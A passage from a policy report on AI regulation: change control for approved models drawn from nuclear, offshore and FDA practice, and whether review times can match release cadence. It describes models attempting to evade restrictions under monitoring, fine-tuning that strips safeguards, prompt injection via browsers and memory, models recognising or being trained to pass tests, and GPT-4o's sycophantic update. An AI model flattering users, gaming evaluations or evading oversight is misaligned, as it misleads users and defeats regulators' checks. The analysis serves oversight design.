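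A preview becomes more informative if the regulator counts the model's attempts to get around restrictions as well as disasters. Suppose the model makes one such attempt in every 10,000 uses, and a separate barrier blocks them all. Testers can measure the barrier's reliability by staging more attempts. If it blocks all of 300,000 staged attempts, its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The rate of successful attempts is then below about one in a billion uses, far lower than the preview could show by itself.

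This is a small fault tree, with one rate measured in use and the other in the laboratory, and it has the weaknesses of fault trees. The staged attempts have to resemble real ones, monitors have to notice attempts that succeed, and the result no longer holds if an update changes the model or the barrier. It also cannot cover routes to harm that bypass the barrier, so the regulator still has to ask what else the model could do. METR (2026) considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than judging one model on its release date, at least for misalignment. The figures from a preview would be more useful as part of such assessments.

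## When would an update to an approved model need new permission?

Permission to deploy is based on evidence about one version of a system, but developers change their AI services constantly. A regulator therefore needs change control, meaning rules for which changes an operator may make alone and which need new permission. The rules must be tight enough that the approval still describes the model in use, but not so tight that a developer has to write to the regulator before fixing a typo in the model's instructions.

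Nuclear power stations also change over several decades, as staff replace pumps, rewrite procedures and update software. Britain and the United States classify these changes differently, and an AI regulator could borrow from both.

### How nuclear and offshore regulators sort changes

In Britain, Licence Condition 22 requires a nuclear licensee to control any modification or experiment on existing plant that may affect safety. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors reissued in April 2026, defines "modification" broadly to include any alteration to buildings, plant, operations, processes or safety cases. The condition covers repairs, software updates and temporary workarounds.

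The licensee starts by putting the proposed change into a category. Schemes vary from site to site, but the guide describes four typical levels.

| Category | What the change could do if someone designed it badly or installed it wrongly | ONR's usual part |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | Greatly increase the radiation risk, for example with a dose above 5 millisieverts off the site | Approval in advance |
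| 2/B | Create a significant hazard on the site, but little off it | Receives notice under agreed procedures |
| 3/C | Create a minor hazard inside a building | Normally none |
| 4/D | Nothing that affects nuclear safety | None |

The grading is deliberately pessimistic. Staff ask how much harm a change could do if it were done badly, usually assuming that no safety system would limit the damage. A routine repair to an important valve can therefore be placed in a high category, even if the fitters are highly skilled.

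Next, the licensee writes a safety justification, which independent assessors and the site's nuclear safety committee review if the category is high enough. The work then goes ahead, in stages where appropriate, and ONR can require its consent before any stage. Afterwards, staff test the altered plant and update the drawings, instructions, training and safety case. ONR can halt a modification at any point, and the licensee then needs its consent to resume.

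The American rule, 10 CFR 50.59, uses a set of questions instead of categories. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), written for the industry, stresses that the operator must first determine that a change is safe. The operator then uses the questions only to decide whether the NRC must review the change, so a safe change may still need permission.

According to the current text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to the licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

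1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident in the safety report occurs
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
5. make possible an accident of a type the safety report does not evaluate
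6. make possible a malfunction with a result the safety report does not evaluate
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
8. depart from the method of calculation that the safety report uses

The last item stops an operator from making a worse plant look acceptable by switching to a more favorable calculation. If none of the eight applies, the operator may make the change. It must keep a written explanation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the regulator may not hear of a change until almost two years later.

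The NRC added the words "more than a minimal increase" to the rule in 1999. Before that, operators and officials had disagreed about what the rule required. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, acknowledged that industry practice differed from what NRC staff expected. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, some operators had abandoned beneficial changes because the license amendment process was so burdensome. Strict change control can thus discourage operators from making improvements.

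Draft industry guidance in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 96-07, Appendix C* (2011) treats an increase in radiation dose as "minimal" if it uses up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit. When NRC staff first proposed that figure, the agency's advisers complained that it lacked "sufficient justification", even though the staff and the industry agreed on it.

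Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes two amendments the NRC has proposed to 50.59. Public comment on them closed on 31 August. The first would let operators use calculated risk to show that a change to a plant increases the risk of an accident only minimally. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the change would have to add less than 1 in 2 million to the yearly chance of core damage, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The second would let an operator revise some of its safety calculations without review if the NRC had approved its process for checking them.

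Offshore regulators mostly ask whether a change undermines the document they accepted. In Britain, an operator can revise its safety case without the authority's acceptance unless the revision makes a "material change". In that case, the operator must submit the revision, normally three months ahead, and wait for acceptance. Under official guidance, a change is likely to be material if it alters the basis on which the authority accepted the original case, for example by adding a new activity on the platform. A thorough review every five years is meant to catch changes that nobody considered material when they were made.

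### What changes inside an AI service

A customer using an AI service interacts with much more than the model's weights, and the developer can change most of the other parts in minutes.

| Part of the service | Typical change | Why it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Another round of post-training | Can alter any behaviour, including behaviour the developer was not working on |
| System instructions (text the developer places before every conversation) | A new sentence about tone | Affects every user at once, with no training |
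| Safety filters | A looser setting, to reduce false alarms | More dangerous requests get through to the same model |
| Tools | A web browser, or access to email | The model can now act as well as answer |
| Memory | Notes kept between conversations | An instruction planted by an attacker can last for weeks |
| Computation per answer | Longer reasoning, or many attempts in parallel | Raises ability with the same weights |
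| Customers' fine-tuning | A company trains its own copy on its records | Can weaken the model's refusals without the developer noticing |

Only the first and last rows involve new weights, so a permission tied to a particular file of weights would not cover the changes in the other five. Fine-tuning can change a model seriously with little effort. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data weakened the safeguards somewhat. Developers have had years to improve their defences, but a regulator still could not assume that a customer's fine-tuned copy was as safe as the approved model.

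It makes more sense to approve the whole configuration, meaning the weights and the instructions, filters, tools and settings around them. The American nuclear rule similarly covers written procedures as well as equipment.

### Three updates through the eight questions

Suppose a regulator has approved an assistant that writes programs and runs them in a sealed environment. The safety case covers two possible accidents, in which the assistant helps a criminal with a cyberattack or escapes the sealed environment. In the approval tests, the safeguards failed to stop 0.4 percent of requests for help with an attack, and the permission sets a limit of 1 percent.

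The developer now plans three updates. The first adds a sentence to the system instructions: "Be warm and encouraging, and keep answers short." The second gives the assistant a browser that can log in to websites with the user's passwords. The third is two weeks of reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. The table applies the eight questions to each update, with safeguards in place of nuclear equipment.

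| Question | Warmer wording | Browser | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is a known accident more than minimally more likely? | Probably not | Yes: a web page can contain hidden instructions to the model | Probably: programming skill helps with hacking |
| 2. Is a safeguard more than minimally more likely to fail? | Perhaps: an encouraging model may refuse less | Yes: a filter that reads text may not understand clicks | Unknown until tested |
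| 3. Would a known accident do more harm? | No | Yes: the model can reach real accounts | Perhaps: a more skilled model can do more damage |
| 4. Would a failed safeguard do more harm? | No | Yes, for the same reason | Perhaps |
| 5. Is a new type of accident possible? | Apparently not | Yes: for example, unwanted purchases | Nobody can say |
| 6. Could a safeguard fail with a new result? | Apparently not | Yes: a leaked password | Nobody can say |
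| 7. Does the update exceed or alter a limit in the permission? | No | Yes: the model leaves its sealed environment | Only if test results cross a limit |
| 8. Does it change the method of showing safety? | No | Yes: the old tests had no browser | Perhaps: the model may now recognise the old tests |
| Result | No permission, if a retest confirms question 2 | Permission needed | Depends on the tests, and on how the regulator treats "unknown" |

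The browser is an easy case, and the questions identify exactly what the new safety argument would have to cover. The other two columns are much less certain.

If the regulator copied the 10 percent rule to define a "minimal" increase, the failure rate could rise by a tenth of the gap between 0.4 and 1 percent, to 0.46 percent. Testers would need about 147,000 independent prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase that small, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They would need only about 4,600 to detect a doubling to 0.8 percent. So the regulator would probably end up defining "minimal" as the smallest increase testers can practically detect, which has little to do with what is dangerous.

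Whether an update creates a new type of accident (question 5) depends on how the developer wrote the safety case. If the case lists "any harmful action on another computer" as one type, hardly any update can create a new one, but if it lists unwanted purchases, deleted files and leaked passwords separately, almost every new tool does. A developer that expects to make many changes therefore has a reason to describe possible accidents as vaguely as it can, and the regulator should resist this when it first approves the model.

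Nuclear engineers can usually answer the screening questions from drawings before anyone touches the plant, because they know what each valve is for. An AI developer has to train the new version first and answer the questions from tests, because reinforcement learning may adjust any of the weights and none of them has a described function. This is workable if the new version stays isolated until the questions are answered, but the screen then controls release and does little about risks during training.

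Question 8 could even discourage developers from improving their tests. They replace tests often, because models become too capable for the old ones to measure, and on a strict reading each replacement would need permission. The American rule has a sensible exception that would carry over to AI. An operator may change an element of its method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or adopt a different method that the NRC has already approved for that use. An AI developer could run the old and new tests side by side and ask permission only if the new test made the model look safer.

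### A routine update that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o's personality several times before, and this update looked like one more adjustment. It combined several changes that each seemed helpful, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI later said that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

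The update passed its checks. Results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system instructions to reduce the model's sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

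This update would probably also have passed the eight questions. A developer that had not listed sycophancy as a hazard would have answered "no" to the questions about known accidents and "apparently not" to the question about new ones, because the screen can only compare an update with harms that somebody has already described. The expert testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, and a screen based only on measurements would have left it out. OpenAI later said that it would let such concerns block future launches, even without a number to support them.

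The first repair was itself an update that changed the wording of the system instructions. If every such change had needed permission, OpenAI would have had to leave the sycophantic version running while it waited. In British nuclear practice, ONR expects licensees to have a faster review for urgent and temporary modifications, with a time limit on each modification and a clear way to return to the approved state.

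The case is less informative about catastrophic risks. Millions of people noticed the flattery within a weekend, but users would not notice from their chats if a model became slightly better at helping with a biological weapon.

### How small changes add up

An operator can stay within the rules at every step and still end up somewhere the regulator would never have approved. Under the 10 percent rule, each change may use a tenth of the margin that remains, so after *n* changes the remaining share of the original margin is

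0.9ⁿ.

Seven changes can use up just over half of the margin, and 22 can use up about 90 percent. In the programming assistant example, 22 such updates would raise the failure rate from 0.4 to about 0.94 percent. At one update a week, that would take five months. The rate would never reach the 1 percent limit, but it would more than double even though no update counted as more than minimal.

The American nuclear rule makes it easier for small changes to add up without new permission. The safety report counts as including the changes the operator has already made, so each new change is compared with the plant as altered. The NRC's 2026 proposal would help by setting a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of core damage, but a plant that began at 1 in 50,000 could still make about 160 changes, each just small enough to need no permission, before reaching it.

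ONR leaves more to judgement. Its inspectors check the combined effect of modifications and whether a licensee has split a high-category change into several smaller ones. Licensees must also keep a register of all current and planned modifications, partly so that two teams do not make conflicting changes to the same equipment. Australia's offshore rules go further and require a revised safety case if a series of modifications would together significantly change the risk of a major accident.

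An AI regulator could detect slow drift by comparing each version of a model with the one it approved, rather than with the previous version. If every update raised the rate of some failure by 5 percent, each increase would look like noise when compared with the version before it. After 20 updates, the rate would be about 2.7 times that of the approved version, a difference that is easy to see.

Interactions between parts are harder to handle. A browser and a memory may each be safe enough alone, but together they let an attacker plant an instruction on a web page that the model remembers and follows a month later. If each of the seven parts in the earlier table has two versions, there are 128 combinations (2⁷). Testing each part separately covers very few of them, so the tests have to run on the exact combination that users will get.

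### Rules already written for software

American medical device regulators have the most developed answer. Retraining improves software that reads medical scans, but a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to avoid a new submission by using a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device.

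Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The protocol would specify where the scans come from and which fixed set of test scans to use, and might require the new version to find at least 92 percent of strokes, with no decline in any age group. The maker can release a version that meets these conditions without a new submission. It cannot release a failing version under the plan, and the ordinary rules apply to any change the plan does not describe.

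Under the NRC's proposal on safety calculations, the agency would likewise approve a process once and then rely on it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards expects this approach to suit established companies with long operating records better than designers of new kinds of reactor. AI developers are more like the second group. The NRC's other proposal would let operators use calculated risk to justify changes they approve themselves. The committee thinks the draft guidance gives operators too little help in judging whether a change preserves enough safety margin, and wants NRC staff to examine this closely in early audits.

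The FDA's approach is hard to copy directly because a stroke detector performs one task, and a few percentages can describe most of what its users need from it. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the tests may miss its worst failures. In a change control plan for such a model, the developer can promise to keep specified measurements within specified limits, but should not claim to guarantee more.

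The European Commission used compute to decide a narrower question, which was when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible as a provider. Its guidelines of July 2025 set the line at one third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. Fine-tuning on the ten examples that stripped GPT-3.5 Turbo of its safeguards would have used far less than a third of the model's original training compute. The rule spares thousands of small companies from duties meant for large developers, which was a reasonable aim, but it would be a poor way to decide which changes are dangerous.

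The guidelines treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so the developer's duties continue without a new decision. The EU's voluntary code of practice has a test closer to the offshore one. Signatories agree to update their safety reports when something materially undermines the reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer.

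The version of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are a new fine-tuning feature, the release of weights and any other new feature. These are good examples because each changes what people can do with a model even if its weights stay the same.

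However, the definition is circular, because the developer has to consider catastrophic risk before it knows whether the change requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. The definition also refers to changes in how a model is deployed, so it may miss another round of reinforcement learning that leaves deployment unchanged. Elsewhere the bill seems to treat such training as a substantial modification, since its count of training compute includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Officials would have to resolve this in regulations, and would have 180 days to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

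Under the bill, a substantial modification requires a published report, which may appear at the same time as the update, but no approval. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes something closer to a gate. A modified model would need a licence, but approval would be automatic if the application was substantially similar to an existing licence and involved no significant increase in capability. This would save the regulator time on minor changes, though "significant" would need the same kind of definition as "minimal".

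### Safety cases that change with the evidence

The rules so far apply mainly before an update goes out. In 2024, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed that developers of frontier models should also use live data to keep their safety cases up to date, an idea taken partly from self-driving car safety. Each important claim gets an indicator and a threshold. If the indicator crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and software flags every part of the argument that relied on it.

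Suppose the safety case claims the model tries to get around its restrictions no more than once in 10,000 uses. At that limit, a service with 10 million uses a day would have about 1,000 attempts a day. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 32 in either direction, so a rise to 1,100 would stand out within a day.

Detection takes longer if the developer first gives a new version to only 1 percent of users, who would make about 10 attempts a day. The developer would probably detect a doubling within a day or two, but would need about three months to detect a 10 percent rise. Starting with fewer users therefore exposes fewer people to a problem, but makes small problems harder to detect.

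Live monitoring also provides very little direct evidence about rare disasters. If an accident happens once in a billion uses, this service would have one about every 100 days, and an update that made it ten times as likely could run for more than a week before the first accident. Indicators work best when they track frequent warning signs, such as blocked attempts, and only if those signs rise when the danger does. They can also change for reasons unrelated to the update. A new trick that spreads on social media may double the number of attacks overnight, so the fairest comparison is between old and new versions running at the same time.

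### An approved range, with a way back

The FDA's plan seems the best starting point, with the pessimistic grading of Licence Condition 22 to decide what belongs in it. The regulator would approve a configuration and a range of changes around it. A developer could make changes within the range by itself, under these conditions:

1. An automatic set of tests runs on the complete new configuration, and compares it with the approved version.
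2. The new version goes to a small share of users first, while monitors compare it with the old one.
3. A named person outside the product team can hold the release, for a reason that need not be a number.
4. The developer keeps the last approved version ready to run, and restores it within a fixed time if an indicator crosses its threshold.
5. The developer enters every change in a register that the regulator can read at any time.

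Some changes would always fall outside the range because of the harm they could cause, such as adding tools that reach new kinds of system, offering customers a new fine-tuning service, removing a safeguard, or publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse. Further reinforcement learning would fall outside if it exceeded a stated amount of compute or if a dangerous ability rose above a stated score. A compute limit alone would miss small but harmful training runs, so the tests for dangerous abilities would also have to apply below it.

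The developer would then release the warmer wording after a few hours of tests, but would submit the browser to the regulator. Whether the round of reinforcement learning needed permission would depend on its results, and "unknown" would count as a reason to ask for it.

If 40 automatic tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an update that changed nothing would fail at least one of them 87 percent of the time, and staff would soon learn to ignore failures. Setting each test's false-alarm rate at 1 in 1,000 cuts that to about 4 percent, but the tests then need more prompts to catch a real decline of the same size. Developers may also train their models to pass the tests, so the regulator should keep some of them secret and replace them from time to time.

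The GPT-4o update might well have passed conditions 1 and 2, since OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and its trial users were pleased. Condition 3 would have given the uneasy testers someone to persuade. If they had failed, condition 4 could have shortened the episode, but only if one of the indicators measured the problem or the developer also had to act on complaints. OpenAI needed 24 hours to restore the old version, which suggests that developers should rehearse rollbacks. A rollback can also bring back a security flaw that the update had fixed, so urgent repairs need a separate, faster route. They could take effect at once and expire after, say, two weeks unless they passed the full tests.

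Small updates can add up to a large change, so the rules should limit the total change. Measuring each update against the fixed baseline mostly achieves this, but the regulator should also review the whole safety case periodically. Offshore operators do so every five years, which is far too long for a model that may be obsolete within one. A review every six months, or after a set number of updates if that comes sooner, would better match how quickly these services change.

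The range of changes a developer can make without new permission should depend on its record, much as ONR gave the second reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C a lighter review than the first. A new developer might start with permission to change little more than wording, and be allowed to retrain its models once auditors had checked a number of its own decisions about which changes were small and agreed with them. A developer that kept calling large changes small would lose that permission and have to apply for approval of each change.

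## Can regulatory review keep pace with AI releases?

British regulators have typically taken about five years to review a nuclear reactor design, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each release a new leading model every two or three months. An AI regulator that took five years to review a model would approve it long after its developer had stopped offering it.

### How long industrial reviews take

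ONR's Generic Design Assessments of three reactor designs each took between four and six years. ONR's *UK European Pressurised Reactor (UK EPR)* dates the assessment of the design now under construction at Hinkley Point C from April 2007 to December 2012. ONR assessed Hitachi-GE's ABWR from April 2013 to December 2017. The UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, entered assessment in January 2017, and ONR accepted it in February 2022.

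The NRC has reviewed two small reactors from the American company NuScale. The company applied for certification of the first, the US600, on 31 December 2016, and the NRC announced the final safety evaluation on 28 August 2020 (NRC 2020). The application for the larger US460 followed in January 2023 (World Nuclear News, *Uprated NuScale SMR design gets US approval*), and the NRC announced its approval in May 2025 (NRC 2025).

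| Review | Period | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | April 2007 to December 2012 | 68 months | 12 months to resolve issues left over from the main assessment |
| UK ABWR | April 2013 to December 2017 | 56 months | 9 months of preparation |
| UK HPR1000 | January 2017 to February 2022 | 61 months | 10 months of preparation |
| NuScale US600 | December 2016 to August 2020 | 44 months | About 3 months before the NRC accepted the application |
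| NuScale US460 | January 2023 to May 2025 | 28 months | About 6 months before the NRC accepted the application |
| Offshore safety case, Britain | Set by regulation | 6 months | Minimum notice before operation, unless the authority allows less |
| Offshore safety case, Australia | Set by regulation | 90 days | The regulator can extend it; 30 days for a revised case |

These totals include time that regulators spent waiting for applicants, which the public records only partly separate out. At the end of 2011, ONR still had 31 unresolved issues with the EPR. ONR's *UK EPR design acceptance* describes how the applicants, EDF and AREVA, then sent more safety evidence and proposed design changes, which the regulators assessed. The assessment of Westinghouse's AP1000 took from 2007 to 2017, but ONR notes that this included a pause of several years. The HPR1000 is the best guide to how long a full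 assessment takes when things go well. According to ONR's *Nuclear regulators complete UK HPR1000 design assessment* (2022), the regulators finished in five years, on the timetable proposed in January 2017.

American review times depend on when the count starts. The NRC counts from the date it accepts an application as complete enough to review. NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* shows that acceptance took from 6 January to 23 March 2017. Utility Dive contrasted a review of less than two years for the US460 with more than three and a half for the US600, but it counted the US460 review from acceptance and the US600 review from application. The review time fell from 41 months to 22, or by almost half, if both are measured from acceptance, and by a little over a third if both are measured from application.

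In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on new reactors within 18 months and gave it 18 months to rewrite its rules, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The NRC's *Generic schedules* shows that the agency immediately adopted an 18-month milestone, but for a shorter part of the process. The order's deadline runs from the first required step to the final decision, while the NRC's milestone runs from acceptance of the application to the final safety evaluation. The agency has left binding deadlines for final decisions to a future rule.

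To certify a design, the NRC also has to issue a formal rule. It issued the rule for the US600 in January 2023, 29 months after the safety evaluation. A design that met the 18-month milestone could therefore still take more than four years if it waited as long as the US460 for acceptance and as long as the US600 for its rule.

Britain also wants to speed up nuclear reviews. Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, reports a two-year target for design assessments.

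### How often AI companies release models

The table lists the models that three companies presented between February 2025 and February 2026 as their best at the time for general use or coding. It leaves out cheaper models and updates released under an existing name.

| Company | Releases | Days between releases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026) | 48, 113, 97, 29, 56 | 56 days |
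| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 87, 75, 55, 56, 73 | 73 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 48, 238, 93 | 93 days |

Choosing which models to count involves some judgement. Adding GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two days before o3, would lower the company's median to 51 days. Google's median is based on only three intervals, and the company released new versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro during the 238-day gap.

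Training a model from scratch takes longer than the gap between releases. Epoch AI estimates that the main training runs of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took roughly three months each. Companies can release models more often because they train several at once and make more than one product from the same pretrained base.

Outside testers have had much less time. METR had about three weeks with o3 before its release, and about four with GPT-5. The June 2026 executive order allows the government up to 30 days before trusted partners get a model.

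Dividing each review time by the median release intervals gives the ratios below. The NuScale rows count from acceptance, as the NRC does.

| Length of review | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR, 68 months | 37 | 28 | 22 |
| UK HPR1000, 61 months | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| UK ABWR, 56 months | 30 | 23 | 18 |
| NuScale US600, 41 months | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| NuScale US460, 22 months | 12 | 9 | 7 |
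| NRC milestone, 18 months | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| British offshore safety case, 6 months | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Australian offshore safety case, 90 days | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| METR's access to GPT-5, about 28 days | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

At OpenAI's pace, about 33 more models would appear during a review as long as the HPR1000 reactor's. If a regulator had begun such a review when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the review would finish in April 2028, three years after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT.

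But the nuclear ratios exaggerate the mismatch, because a reactor is in use for much longer than a model. The five-year British review is about 8 percent of the life of a reactor designed to run for 60 years. GPT-4 was available in ChatGPT for a little over two years, and the same share of that is about nine weeks. A review of two or three months would therefore be roughly as large a share of a model's working life as the British review is of a reactor's. The offshore review periods are already close to that length.

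### How many reviews would be under way at once

The regulator's workload depends on how many models arrive as well as how long each review takes. A result from queueing theory called Little's law connects the two:

*L* = *λW*

- *L* is the average number of reviews in progress.
- *λ* is the number of models that arrive each year.
- *W* is the average length of a review, in years.

Suppose that five developers each release six models a year, about as many as OpenAI and Anthropic in the table. That makes 30 models, or one every 12 days. If each review takes 90 days, the regulator is always working on the models that arrived in the last 90 days, so on average it has

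30 × 90/365 = 7.4

reviews under way. With four-year reviews the figure is 30 × 4 = 120, and most of those models would be obsolete before the regulator reached a decision.

If OpenAI releases a model every 56 days and each review takes 90 days, a regulator would have about 1.6 OpenAI models under review at any time, on average. It would often have to start reviewing one model before finishing the last, so it could not apply the lessons of one review to the next as easily as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation did with the two reactor vessels at Hinkley Point C.

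A regulator can keep pace even if each review takes longer than the gap between releases, as long as it has enough teams to review several models at once. If developers submit a model every 56 days, a 90-day review delays each one by 90 days, but models still come out every 56 days. The regulator falls behind only if it reviews fewer models a year than developers submit.

Even with exactly enough teams for the average workload, there would be long delays, because models don't arrive at even intervals. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on the 24th. The next table uses a standard queueing formula to estimate how long a model would wait for a free team. It assumes that 30 models a year arrive at random times, each occupies one team, and reviews average 90 days but vary widely in length.

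| Review teams | Reviews they could finish in a year | Share of time each team is busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | All of it | Grows without limit |
| 8 | 32 | 92 percent | 115 days |
| 9 | 36 | 82 percent | 27 days |
| 10 | 41 | 74 percent | 10 days |

If every review took exactly 90 days, the waits would be about half as long. In either case, adding two teams to a group of eight removes most of the wait. The extra teams would leave some experts idle at times, which an agency may find hard to justify when it asks for money.

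### Ways to shorten the wait

A regulator can start talking to a developer long before the developer applies. NuScale says that NRC staff spent about 40,000 hours discussing its first design before the company submitted nearly 12,000 pages of technical information. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 22 years of one person's time, none of it counted in the 41-month review. Early engagement moves work to a time when nobody is waiting for a decision, and it lets the applicant fix problems while changes are still easy. But officials who have helped shape an application for years may find it harder to reject.

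This approach would fit AI developers in some ways, because a regulator could study a company's security, monitoring and usual test methods once and reuse most of that work for each new model.

Regulators could also review a model while it is still in training. The NRC is making a similar change to its public hearings, in which opponents of a licence can contest it. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that hearings will now start as soon as the agency admits a disputed issue, instead of after its staff finish their technical review. The NRC expects most hearings to take about a year and the simplest about six months. It has not changed its standards for applicants.

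Suppose that 50 days of a 90-day AI model review cover the developer's security, test plans and early checkpoints, and only the other 40 require the finished model. If the first part takes place during training, the developer waits 40 days after training instead of 90. The regulator still has an average of 7.4 reviews under way, because each review occupies a team for as long as before. The regulator would also waste some effort on models that developers later abandon. The 40 days are hard to reduce because early checkpoints are a poor guide to the finished model.

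A regulator could save more work by approving a family of models. The US460 reactor design is partly based on the US600, which helps explain why its review took 22 months, compared with 41 for the US600. The NRC has also adopted a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors build on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. An AI regulator could likewise accept tests that Britain's AI Security Institute has already done.

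If 10 of the 30 models each year are new and need 120 days of review, while the other 20 belong to approved families and need 20 days each, the average review takes 53 days. The regulator then has about 4.4 reviews under way at a time instead of 7.4. But it has to decide which models belong to a family, and the names developers give them are not a reliable guide. It would need rules like those for deciding when an update needs new permission.

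Automated testing speeds up only part of a review. If running the tests takes 30 days of a 90-day review and automation cuts that to 3, the review still takes 63 days, because people have to design the tests, read the results and argue with the developer about what they mean. Automation is most useful when a model changes slightly and the regulator wants to repeat tests it already trusts.

Some companies want AI to write licensing documents. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) objects to this for nuclear plants, arguing that a licence application exists to make people reason about the plant, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. A language model can produce the application without anyone having done that thinking. The same objection would apply to an AI developer that asked its own model to write the safety case.

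Regulators can also finish sooner by narrowing the review. *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment* (Atherton, 2026) describes a shorter British assessment that stops after two of the three steps. It took just over two years for Holtec's small reactor, compared with up to five for the full process, but it covers only the fundamentals of a design and leaves out the detailed assessment. The full process remains slow. Rolls-Royce's small reactor entered it in April 2022 and, according to ONR, reached the third step in July 2024. An AI regulator that advertised a 30-day review should state what the review leaves out.

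### What happens when the deadline passes

Legislators can simply give the regulator a deadline. How much safety this costs depends on what happens when the regulator misses it.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period fixed by statute. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or capacity, the developer could "deploy without penalty". Even a finished evaluation could not block a release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would make its own decision and publish the findings and its response.

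In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls this a mandate "whose failure mode is automatic permission". The requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. In the six-team example, the regulator can finish only 24 of 30 reviews a year, so at least six models a year would be released without a completed evaluation. Developers would also have little reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, since its delays would not hold up their releases.

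Khan thinks disclosure and liability may be enough for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo them. Khan also recognises an advantage in OpenAI's design, which avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this criticism. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and developers could use other outside testers before or alongside CAISI. Because CAISI could not block a release, missing a deadline would only deprive the public of its findings. But those findings could matter a great deal. A developer that had to publish a finding that its model could help build a biological weapon would be under heavy pressure to delay the release, but it would face no such pressure if CAISI had not finished its tests.

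As an alternative, Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline. Australia's offshore regulator already has a similar rule. If it cannot decide on a safety case within 90 days, it must tell the operator and propose a new timetable, and the operator may not go ahead in the meantime. The American nuclear milestones instead put pressure on the NRC by requiring it to report when it issues a safety evaluation late.

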